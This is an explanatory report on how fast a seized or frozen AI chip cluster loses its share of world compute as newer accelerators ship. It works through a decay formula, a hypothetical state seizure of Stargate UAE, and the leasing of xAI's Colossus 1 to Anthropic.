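# How fast a seized AI cluster loses strategic value as newer chips ship

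## What it means for working chips to become obsolete

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic these models use. Anyone who wants to stay near the front of the field has to keep buying them. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, now releases a faster generation about once a year, and the world's data centers are adding computing power at an increasing rate. An owner who can no longer buy newer chips has a fixed stock. A state could end up in that position if it seized a foreign-owned data center on its territory and then lost access to new chips.

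Strategic obsolescence, unlike physical failure, is a working chip's loss of value relative to the computing power others have. As long as power, cooling and software keep working, a five-year-old accelerator in a seized cluster does as many operations per second as it did when new. But the cluster may matter far less by then, because rivals will have installed many times as much computing power. There is no public record of a government seizing a large AI cluster, so the evidence has to come from analogues, such as Nvidia's V100 of 2017, and from projections for real sites, such as the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi.

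### What limits a chip

How fast an accelerator finishes a job depends on its arithmetic speed, its memory capacity, its memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units) and its links to other chips. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes a simple way to find the bottleneck, called roofline analysis. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can do in the time one byte takes to arrive. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 590 operations per byte. If a job has fewer operations per byte, bandwidth limits its speed and the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

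Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, often falls well below that line. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. At 8 bits per parameter, a single user's request takes about two operations for every byte read. Serving many users together raises this ratio because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, but in this simplified picture an H100 needs about 300 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the limit. Arithmetic speed matters more when the chip reads a long prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens at once. The links between chips also matter when a model is too large for one chip.

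Training processes text in huge batches, so its speed usually depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Frontier training, or training a model from scratch at the scale of the largest current runs, also needs very fast links between chips, because tens of thousands of them must exchange results throughout the run. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on much less data, uses the same kind of arithmetic but far less of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4×10^20 FLOP, roughly a millionth of a frontier run. Fine-tuning still needs enough memory to hold the model and the intermediate values of training, though some methods reduce this by training only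 a small set of added parameters.

### Nvidia's generations

The table gives one representative chip for each generation, with peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the release years, the memory sizes of chips up to the B300, and the B300's speed and power. The Rubin specifications come from Jon Peddie Research, and the other values come from Nvidia's data sheets.

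| Generation and chip | Year | 8-bit speed | Speed in shortest floating-point format | Memory | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere, A100 | 2020 | 624 (integers) | 312 (16-bit) | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| Hopper, H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| Blackwell, B200 | 2024 | 4,500 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,000 W |
| Blackwell Ultra, B300 | 2025 | 4,500 | 14,000 (4-bit) | 270 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,100 W |
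| Rubin | 2026 | — | up to 50,000 (4-bit, sparse) | up to 288 GB | up to 22 TB/s | — |
| Rubin Ultra; Feynman | announced for 2027; 2028 | — | — | — | — | — |

The Rubin speed is not directly comparable with the speeds in the rows above it because it is a "sparse" figure. The chip skips zeros in data arranged to contain many of them, which raises the headline speed.

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data-center chips from 2006 to 2025. Peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and bandwidth took between 3.29 and 3.41 years to double, release prices about five years, and power draw about fifteen. When only the best chip of each year was counted, doubling times were shorter, at 1.32 years for 16-bit speed, about 2.7 for memory size and bandwidth, and 8.45 for power. Memory has therefore fallen steadily behind arithmetic speed, so the balance between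 the two matters a lot when comparing an old chip with a new one.

These are theoretical peak rates, which real workloads seldom reach, but they compare chips using the same number format. A well-known estimate, "Huang's law", compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, and Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Other estimates are lower. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, put the doubling time at about 2.3 years for arithmetic and about four for memory. Both studies find that arithmetic improves faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues say such gaps between estimates arise because broader surveys give weight to seldom-used chips and treat the tensor operations that modern AI relies on separately.

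Recent gains also differ from the long-run average. Between the H100 and the B300, 8-bit speed rose 2.3-fold in three years, a doubling time of about two and a half years. The larger gain was in 4-bit arithmetic, where the B300 runs at seven times the H100's top speed. An H100 owner falls behind by that larger factor only in work that others move to 4 bits. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use in past cycles.

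### The H100-equivalent and its limits

Comparing stocks of mixed chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. A B300 counts as about 2.3 H100e and an A100 as about 0.3. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that format to be widely used for inference and for training at the major laboratories. It calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

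The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export controls, shows how imperfect the H100e measure is. BestHub's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs* lists the chip at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with 96 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s. Its arithmetic speed makes it equal to 0.15 H100e. But its bandwidth is about a fifth higher than an H100's, so it should generate text faster than an H100 when there are few simultaneous users. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), analysts at SemiAnalysis, reported before mass production that one of Nvidia's new chips for China, evidently the H20, would beat the H100 by over 20% in language-model inference. By the roofline arithmetic above, the H20 keeps its advantage up to about 45 simultaneous users, beyond which the H100's greater arithmetic speed makes it faster. The low H100e score is a fair guide to the H20's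 performance in training.

The H200 is a milder case. It counts as exactly one H100e, the same as the H100, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, points out that it does better at inference because it has the same logic die with more and better memory.

The unit can also overvalue older hardware for inference, because newer systems combine more memory with faster links across a whole rack, and for some work these matter more than 8-bit speed. Epoch AI has begun to measure this with an index that includes memory and communication between chips. According to its *AI chips*, world capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A stock of chips that did not grow during that year would have kept 38% of its original share of 8-bit computing power, but only 22% of its original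 share of agentic inference capacity.

NVIDIA claims much larger gaps. It says its GB300 racks, built around the B300, deliver up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200 servers on one agentic coding benchmark when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times when running the larger Kimi K3. The B300's 8-bit speed per watt of chip power is only about 1.4 times the H200's. A seller's "up to" figures are the favorable end of the range, but the direction agrees with Epoch AI's index.

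Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its world total, so the total slightly understates the share held by any stock of chips that is still running. The effect is probably small, because the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total even if no chip ever fails.

### The decay formula

A frozen stock's compute share is its H100-equivalents divided by those of all AI accelerators in the world. Suppose that a constant fraction of the surviving chips fails for good each year and nobody replaces them. After t years a fraction e^(−at) of the stock remains, where a is the rate of attrition. If the world stock meanwhile grows at a constant rate g, it has multiplied by e^(gt). Dividing one by the other gives

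share(t) = share(0) × e^(−(a+g)t).

Both rates are continuous, so a world stock that triples every year has g = ln 3, or about 1.10. The share's half-life is 0.69/(a+g) years.

Estimates of g are high. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025. It later found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock settles to that pace, g is about 0.92. At these two growth rates, the half-life with no attrition is between seven and a half and nine months.

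Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, so a hypothetical cluster of 150,000 H100s would have held just under 1%. If that share is rounded to 1% and the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, the share falls to 0.4% after one year, 0.16% after two and 0.01% after five. If 5% of the chips also fail each year, the owner loses 23% of the hardware over five years, and the share ends at 0.008% instead of 0.01%. Chip failures matter to the cluster's operators, but they reduce its share far less than growth in the world total does.

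Better chips account for roughly a quarter to a half of g, and the rest comes from selling more chips. The long-run trend in 16-bit speed corresponds to a rate of 0.48 a year, and the slower 8-bit improvement from the H100 to the B300 corresponds to about 0.27, compared with a g of 0.92 to 1.10. These shares are rough because the trend for new models is not the same as the trend for the mix of chips on sale. Still, a frozen stock would keep losing strategic value during a pause in chip design if factories kept raising their output.

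Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, uses the same expression to study how often to replace computers in orbit, and observes that hardware often becomes economically obsolete before it wears out. His g is the rate at which the best hardware's performance per watt improves, which makes sense for a satellite with a fixed power supply. This rate is slower than the growth of the world stock. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per watt among the top chips doubled every 1.57 years, so a top chip would have half the performance per watt of the best hardware after about nineteen months. Turyshev's g suits an owner short of electricity, while the growth of the world stock is the right g for an owner who wants to know how much of the world's computing it controls.

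Turyshev also sums the frozen stock's decaying value over time. Over T years, the total is (1 − e^(−(a+g)T))/(a+g). If the world stock triples yearly, the total never exceeds 0.91 years, however long the chips last. The frozen stock's lifetime output, weighted by its share of the world stock at the time, is therefore equivalent to at most about eleven months at its starting share, and two-thirds of that comes in the first year.

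These estimates assume a constant g, which isn't guaranteed. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, far faster than they have since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales appear in the data. If world growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the half-life would lengthen to about twenty months.

### Three measures of value

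Compute share is a chip stock's fraction of the world's AI computing power. It roughly indicates how many experiments or users the owner can support compared with everyone else, but it is a less useful measure of the owner's position against any particular rival. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A seized cluster is small from the start compared with what any of those companies holds, but even 1% of the world total is a lot compared with a middling state's holdings.

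The ability to do frontier training is closer to a threshold. The largest run in the same Epoch AI summary is Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If the 150,000 H100s sustained 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could match that in about 100 days. But the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the cluster would need 500 days to match the largest run a year later, and nearly seven years to match the largest run the year after that. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The Institute for Progress, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, judged that Hopper chips would remain usable for frontier training throughout 2026, four years after the H100 came out. An owner with a fixed number of them will have too few for frontier training before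 the chips themselves become unsuitable for it. Better training methods offset some of this shortage by letting a smaller run match last year's best model, but rivals with more chips can use the same methods.

A chip's absolute usefulness for a given task hardly declines. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish the fine-tuning job described earlier in less than twenty minutes, and they would take the same time in 2031. Their usefulness may even rise, since their owner can load a better model whenever someone publishes one that fits in their memory. It is harder to decide which tasks have a value that doesn't depend on rivals' computing power. Translating documents or sorting satellite images is worth about as much whatever computers other countries have, but the value of old chips for defending a network against attackers who use newer models depends partly on the size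 of the rival's stock.

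## Stargate UAE: a seized campus's share of world compute

Stargate UAE is a cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its main user will be the American company OpenAI. Enough of its plans are public to work through the decay formula with real numbers. A government that seized the cluster would start with some of the newest accelerators but could not expect to receive more. The seizure is hypothetical, and nothing in the public record shows that the UAE intends one.

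### The campus and its chips

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes Stargate UAE from the UAE-US AI Campus, which people often confuse. The campus is a master plan for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centers on about 26 square kilometers, and Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. G42, an Abu Dhabi-backed technology group, is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts (MW) should come online in 2026, while the other four gigawatts of the campus are only planned. According to Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026), the UAE's AI minister expects Stargate UAE to cost more than $30 billion, about 50% more than estimated in spring 2025.

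When the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it and Nvidia would supply GB300 systems, which use the B300 chip. Epoch AI lists G42 as the owner and OpenAI as the user.

Construction has moved quickly. Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reported in February 2026 that, according to the contractor, the structures for the first 200 MW were up and mechanical and electrical work was well under way. In May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that a first batch of advanced AI chips had reached the country. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), which covered his speech, does not give the number of chips or their intended building. By August, Khazna, G42's data-center company, had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and was installing equipment inside. One of its executives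 told Khaleej Times that customers would receive capacity before the end of the year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October, however, The National still found it unclear how far the first phase had progressed. As of late November 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that any of it is running.

The number of chips is also uncertain. In data from June 2026, Epoch AI projected 250,000 H100e at the site on 1 December 2026 and 2 million on 1 January 2028. The first figure is about 100,000 B300s if each counts as 2.5 H100e, as in Epoch AI's shipment data, or about 110,000 if each counts as 2.3, based on the specifications given earlier.

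The power supply gives a rough check on the projection of 250,000 H100e. Spread over 100,000 chips, 200 MW comes to 2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI rates a B300 at 1.4 kilowatts, which leaves 0.6 kilowatts per chip for other processors, networking and cooling. That is tight, because a whole data center typically draws about twice the combined rating of its chips. If the 200 MW covers everything on the site, it can run only about 70,000 B300s, or 180,000 H100e. The projection makes more sense if 200 MW is the power available to the computers alone.

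The chips also need American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That is 80,000 to 90,000 H100e, about a third of what Epoch AI projected for the first 200 MW. The rest would have to come under further licences or those held by G42's American partners. Each later phase also depends on American approval, so after a takeover the campus would probably receive no more chips.

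The projected increase to 2 million H100e by 2028 assumes both more chips and newer ones. If that figure describes the full gigawatt, the site would have eight times the computing power while using five times the electricity.

### What a takeover would mean

G42 already owns the site, so a seizure would not require a change of ownership. The state, or G42 on its behalf, would end OpenAI's use of the machines and run them for its own purposes. The operator would then have to keep the cluster running without support from Nvidia or Oracle, and the projection below assumes that it could.

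Analysts of Gulf data centers worry that a host state has leverage over tenants because it controls the electricity, the network links, the entry of foreign staff and the courts that would hear a dispute. The state could threaten to interrupt a tenant's work during an unrelated quarrel, and the threat might succeed without anyone seizing the servers.

The harm from such a threat depends on how much of the tenant's computing is on the site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The first 200 MW would equal 14% of that. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace the same chips would be less than 4% of what it uses at the end of 2026. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means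 12, the full gigawatt at Stargate UAE would supply about a twelfth of its capacity, and an interruption would be painful but probably wouldn't cripple the company.

Relations between the parties look close. The ambassador said in his May speech that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a partnership on 2 November 2026 to use OpenAI's models in oil production and trading. A takeover would put these ties and future chip deliveries at risk.

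The more immediate danger to the site comes from outside the country. The National reports that Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026 and that the Iranian military identified Stargate as a target in an April video. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was redesigning the 5 GW campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities, air defenses and duplicated power and cooling. Spreading the same chips across several sites wouldn't change their share of world compute, but it could make them less useful for frontier training, because large runs work best when the chips are close together.

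### The share at the start

To calculate the campus's share, we need a world total for the end of 2026, but Epoch AI's newest stated total is for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the accelerators sold by then at about 20 million H100e, up from the January figure of "more than 15 million". Some of those chips had not yet been installed. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips wait three months for installation, or about 12 million if they wait six.

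Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that world computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate applied to the whole of 2026, the running stock would reach about 42 million H100e and the total sold about 52 million. The total sold can also be estimated from yearly additions. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e arrived that year. If additions are 2.5 times as large in 2026, they come to 33 million, and the total sold reaches 53 million. The two methods use overlapping data, so their agreement checks only the arithmetic.

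This projection uses 40 million H100e as a placeholder for the AI chips running worldwide in December 2026. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would then have 0.6% of the world's AI computing power. If the site had only 180,000 H100e, its share would be 0.45%.

This would be a substantial holding for a single state. In its October summary, Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the running stock is distributed the same way, all other countries together have about 7 million H100e, and the first 200 MW would be 3.5% of that. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch AI expected for July 2026, Horinger has under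 80,000, less than a third of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi.

The campus looks much smaller when compared with the output of chip factories. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, the second-largest source of supply, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, the accelerators it makes with Google. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of Stargate's first phase, 250,000 H100e, about every eleven or twelve days. If the world stock is 40 million H100e and is growing 2.5-fold a year, all suppliers together add that much in about two and a half days.

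### How the share would fall

The table applies the decay formula to 250,000 H100e seized in December 2026, with no chip failures.

| Growth of the world stock | At seizure | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Share halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 0.63% | 0.42% | 0.28% | 0.19% | 20 months |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.63% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.04% | 9 months |
| 3.3-fold a year | 0.63% | 0.19% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 7 months |

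In the middle case, the owner's share of the world's computing power falls from 1/160 to 1/2,500 over three years. In the slow case, the share after three years is almost five times as large, but it has still fallen by more than two-thirds.

An error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the world total because it compounds. If the true total is 50 million H100e instead of 40 million, the campus starts at 0.5% and reaches each later share in the middle row about three months early. By the third year, the shares in the fastest and slowest growth cases differ by a factor of more than ten.

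If the world's agentic inference capacity kept growing at its recent, faster pace, the campus's share would halve in about five and a half months.

### The evidence for the growth rate

Epoch AI has published two estimates of growth in computing capacity. The earlier one is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1, and the October 2026 one is about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI fitted both trends to the H100e sold in each quarter, so both are growth rates of additions, even though the earlier one is worded as growth in total capacity. Only the earlier period includes 2023, when sales of the H100 took off.

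The earlier estimate also relies on data that somewhat overstate growth. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and late 2022 for Google, but only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so some of the apparent growth comes from adding three suppliers partway through. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal, because those companies made less than 10% of all chips when they were added.

A campus's share of world compute depends on how fast the total stock of compute grows, which can differ for years from how fast annual additions grow. When additions have grown at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. After a surge in additions, the stock grows faster for a while because there are many new chips compared with those already installed. This is roughly what happened in 2025, when additions were 2.7 times those of 2024 and the stock tripled. If additions now grow 2.5-fold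 every year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, then settle close to 2.5-fold a year.

So 2.5-fold is a reasonable middle case for the years just after a seizure in December 2026, though it may be slightly low for the first year. The 3.3-fold case is more useful as an upper bound than as a forecast, because it would require a return to the average pace of a period that began with almost no H100s in the world.

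Data for Nvidia alone go back further. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to the end of 2024. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips loses half its share of the total in about ten months. The period includes years before ChatGPT, so a half-life of less than a year isn't just a result of the boom that followed.

### What could slow the world down

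Growth of 2.5-fold a year can't continue indefinitely, and electricity is one constraint. The world's AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Speed per watt among the top chips has been improving about 1.55-fold a year, so a stock that grows 2.5-fold needs about 1.6 times as much power each year, or about four times as much after three years. The National reports that about 2,300 GW of projects are waiting to connect to the American grid, and cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that data-center demand in 2030 could exceed available grid capacity by more than 250 GW. Many projects in such queues never get built, so the 2,300 GW figure is better evidence of delay than of demand.

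The UAE is in a better position to supply the power. Running all year, the campus's first 200 MW would use about 1% as much electricity as the country consumed in 2025. The full gigawatt would use almost three times as much as all the country's data centers do now, but new solar, battery and gas projects could supply it. A government holding the campus with a fixed stock of chips could probably keep it powered while rivals elsewhere waited for grid connections. That would slow the fall in the campus's share of world compute but wouldn't raise it.

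Memory chips are another possible bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May 2026 that memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. If memory makers can't raise their output fast enough, accelerator makers will have to build fewer chips or pay more to make each one.

Money may become the tightest limit. In May, Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the amount of compute added each year grows about 2.2-fold annually. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of these companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the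 third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, and Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But spending can't grow 70% a year for long unless AI also raises economic growth a great deal.

Suppose spending stops growing at the end of 2026, a harsher assumption than Epoch AI makes. If the running stock rises from 16 million to 40 million H100e during 2026, the world adds 24 million that year. With flat spending and chips that become 30% more cost-effective each year, it adds 31 million in 2027 and 41 million in 2028. The seized campus's share would halve in about fifteen months.

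If chips also stopped improving and the world kept adding 24 million H100e every year, the stock would reach 64 million after one year and 88 million after two, and the campus's share would halve in twenty months. This is almost the same as the slow case in the table. For the first two years, stock growth of 1.5-fold a year therefore corresponds to no growth in the computing power that factories deliver each year.

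The half-life would therefore be much longer than twenty months only if deliveries fell below their 2026 level. That could happen if a war stopped chip production or a financial crash led companies to cancel orders. A milder slowdown would add some months to the half-life of a frozen stock.

### Seizing the campus in 2026 or in 2028

The share of world compute a government could seize depends heavily on when it acts, because the campus should grow faster than the world stock until it is complete. If the projections hold, Stargate UAE will grow eightfold in thirteen months, from 250,000 to 2 million H100e. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world stock would grow 2.7-fold in that time, from 40 million to about 108 million.

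In January 2028 the full gigawatt would therefore account for about 1.9% of world computing power, three times the share of the first 200 MW in December 2026. The share would be 1.4% if the world stock had grown 3.3-fold a year, and 3.2% if it had grown 1.5-fold a year. A government that had seized the first 200 MW in 2026 and received nothing since would by then hold 0.23% in the middle case.

The larger stock would lose its share at the same rate as the smaller one, falling from 1.9% to 0.7% after one year and 0.3% after two. If the government waited until 2028 to seize the full gigawatt, its share would stay above the 0.6% it would have started with in 2026 for about fourteen months.

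An early seizure would also forfeit the later deliveries. The accelerators in the first 200 MW would cost a little over $4 billion at the $43,000 per B300 that Epoch AI uses. If the government seized them in December 2026, it would give up 1.75 million H100e of newer hardware due over the following year, seven times what it had gained. The incentive not to seize weakens as the last planned delivery approaches, unless another phase follows. The supplier therefore has a reason to deliver in stages and always keep some shipments outstanding, which matters most while the host still expects them to arrive.

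These figures depend on a construction schedule that may slip. Delay lowers a new cluster's share of world compute, just as age lowers an old one's. If the first 200 MW starts running six months late with the same chips, its initial share is about 0.4% instead of 0.6%. The 2028 figure is even less certain, because the remaining 800 MW needs chips, licences and buildings, and the redesign to protect against air attack could slow or scatter the construction.

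### Growth compared with broken chips

If 5% of the chips fail each year and the owner can't replace them, the first-year loss of share rises from 60% to 62% in the middle case and from 33% to 37% in the slow case.

Failures would disable about 5,000 of the campus's 100,000 B300s in a year, and smuggling in that many replacements is at least conceivable. But because computing power is growing elsewhere, keeping the campus's original share of the world total in the middle case would require the owner to add about 150,000 B300s in the first year alone, and more in each year after that.

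Unlike ordinary wear, a strike on the site could sharply reduce the campus's share of world compute. The first phase occupies two buildings of equal size, so losing one would halve the share in a day. Growth in the rest of the world would take about nine months to do the same.

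## Colossus 1: from the largest AI cluster to rented capacity

Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has about as much computing power as the first phase of Stargate UAE is expected to have. Elon Musk's company xAI built it to train its Grok models, and for almost ten months it was the largest AI data center in the world. Twenty months after it opened, SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, which develops the competing Claude models. Colossus 1's computing power has hardly changed since late 2025, so its history gives some idea of how quickly a leading cluster falls behind once it stops growing, although nobody seized the site and its owner never lost access to new chips.

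### Losing the record

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100 equivalents on 2 September 2024, overtaking a Google campus that had 80,000. By mid-February 2025 it had 200,000. An Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed it in June 2025, although xAI was still adding chips and soon brought Colossus 1 to about 280,000. The estimate falls to 210,000 in autumn 2025, recovers in November and then stays level.

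The table compares Colossus 1 with the largest site on each date, in H100e. The last row is a projection.

| Date | Colossus 1 | Largest site | Colossus 1 relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | Colossus 1 | 100% |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | Colossus 1 | 100% |
| July 2025 | 280,000 | New Carlisle, 300,000 | 93% |
| November 2025 | 280,000 | Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | 76% |
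| Early May 2026 | 280,000 | New Carlisle, 690,000 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 280,000 | Colossus 2, 1,100,000 | 25% |

When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, five other sites in Epoch AI's data were larger. One was xAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which had no AI chips running in early September 2025 and 560,000 H100e by April 2026.

The record for largest AI cluster doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. The world stock of AI compute is growing more slowly, so a site that stops growing falls behind the largest sites faster than it loses its share of world compute. Colossus 1 had about 1.8% of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world stock reaches 40 million H100e in December 2026, as the Stargate UAE projection assumes, Colossus 1's share will be 0.7%.

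Current building plans suggest that the record will rise more slowly from here. Epoch AI expects a Google campus to take the lead from Colossus 2 in October 2027 with 2 million H100e, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. At that pace, the record would double about every ten months from July 2026. Plans this far ahead often slip, but companies may also enlarge sites or announce new ones, so it is too early to call this a slowdown.

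### Why SpaceX rented it out

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The rental of Colossus 1 followed on 6 May. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that within the month it would use all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

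By then xAI no longer trained its main models at Colossus 1. According to an earlier version of the prospectus, excerpted by the software developer Willison (2026), xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. In a post that Willison also quotes, Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 "as SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2". *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that SpaceX also told investors such deals let it "monetize unused compute capacity" and still take the capacity back later for its own work.

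These statements explain why Colossus 1 was available, but not why xAI had moved its training, and none of them gives the age of the chips as a reason. One plausible reason is size, because Colossus 2 had twice as much computing power as Colossus 1 by April. Colossus 2's size also made Colossus 1 easier to give up. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of xAI's total computing power, Colossus 1 provided between 40% and 47% of it at the end of 2025, but by April Colossus 2 alone had as much as the two sites combined had in December.

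Press reports offer several other reasons, which could all be true at once. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into data-transfer delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also cites the mix of chips as a possible key reason for the lease. That article relies on a report from the brokerage Mirae Asset, whose securities firm is listed as an underwriter in SpaceX's prospectus, so it deserves less weight than an independent analysis. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* emphasizes that SpaceX was about to sell shares and wanted a large paying customer, and that Grok alone may not have brought in enough money to justify the site.

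The contract is evidence against age as the main reason, because it covers some of SpaceX's newest hardware as well as its oldest. The financial newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a revised prospectus in which the deal covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips across both Memphis sites. Colossus 1 has a little over 220,000 of them, so roughly 100,000 must be at Colossus 2, where the chips are newer. If those are GB200s or GB300s, they have nearly as much 8-bit computing power as all of Colossus 1.

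For the same reason, the fee does not show what the older chips are worth. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both sites, and either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice. The arrangement has since grown. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and that Anthropic can end the contract on 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in January and March 2027.

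Musk also reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison saw this as a new supply risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Musk's power to do this resembles the leverage a host government would have over OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, except that an American court could hear the dispute.

Anthropic's motive is better documented. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the new capacity would serve paying Claude subscribers, and it raised their usage limits the same day. Its head of computing, Tom Brown, wrote that the company would use the Colossus chips for inference. These are statements of intent from May, and there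 is no public record of what has run on the machines since. Even if Colossus 1 only serves customers, it can free Anthropic's other chips for training.

### What a frontier run needs

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of text and compute small corrections to the model's parameters. They have to combine these corrections before the next step can begin, so at every step, for weeks, every chip waits for the slowest one and for the data exchange to finish. Builders therefore want fast links and identical chips, preferably close together. In inference, however, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can answer its own requests, so old and new servers can work side by side at different speeds.

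An xAI press release reposted on bubbles.town lists H100s, H200s and GB200s in Colossus 1 but doesn't give the number of each. robonomics assumes 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. That mix comes to about 270,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate, so it is at least plausible.

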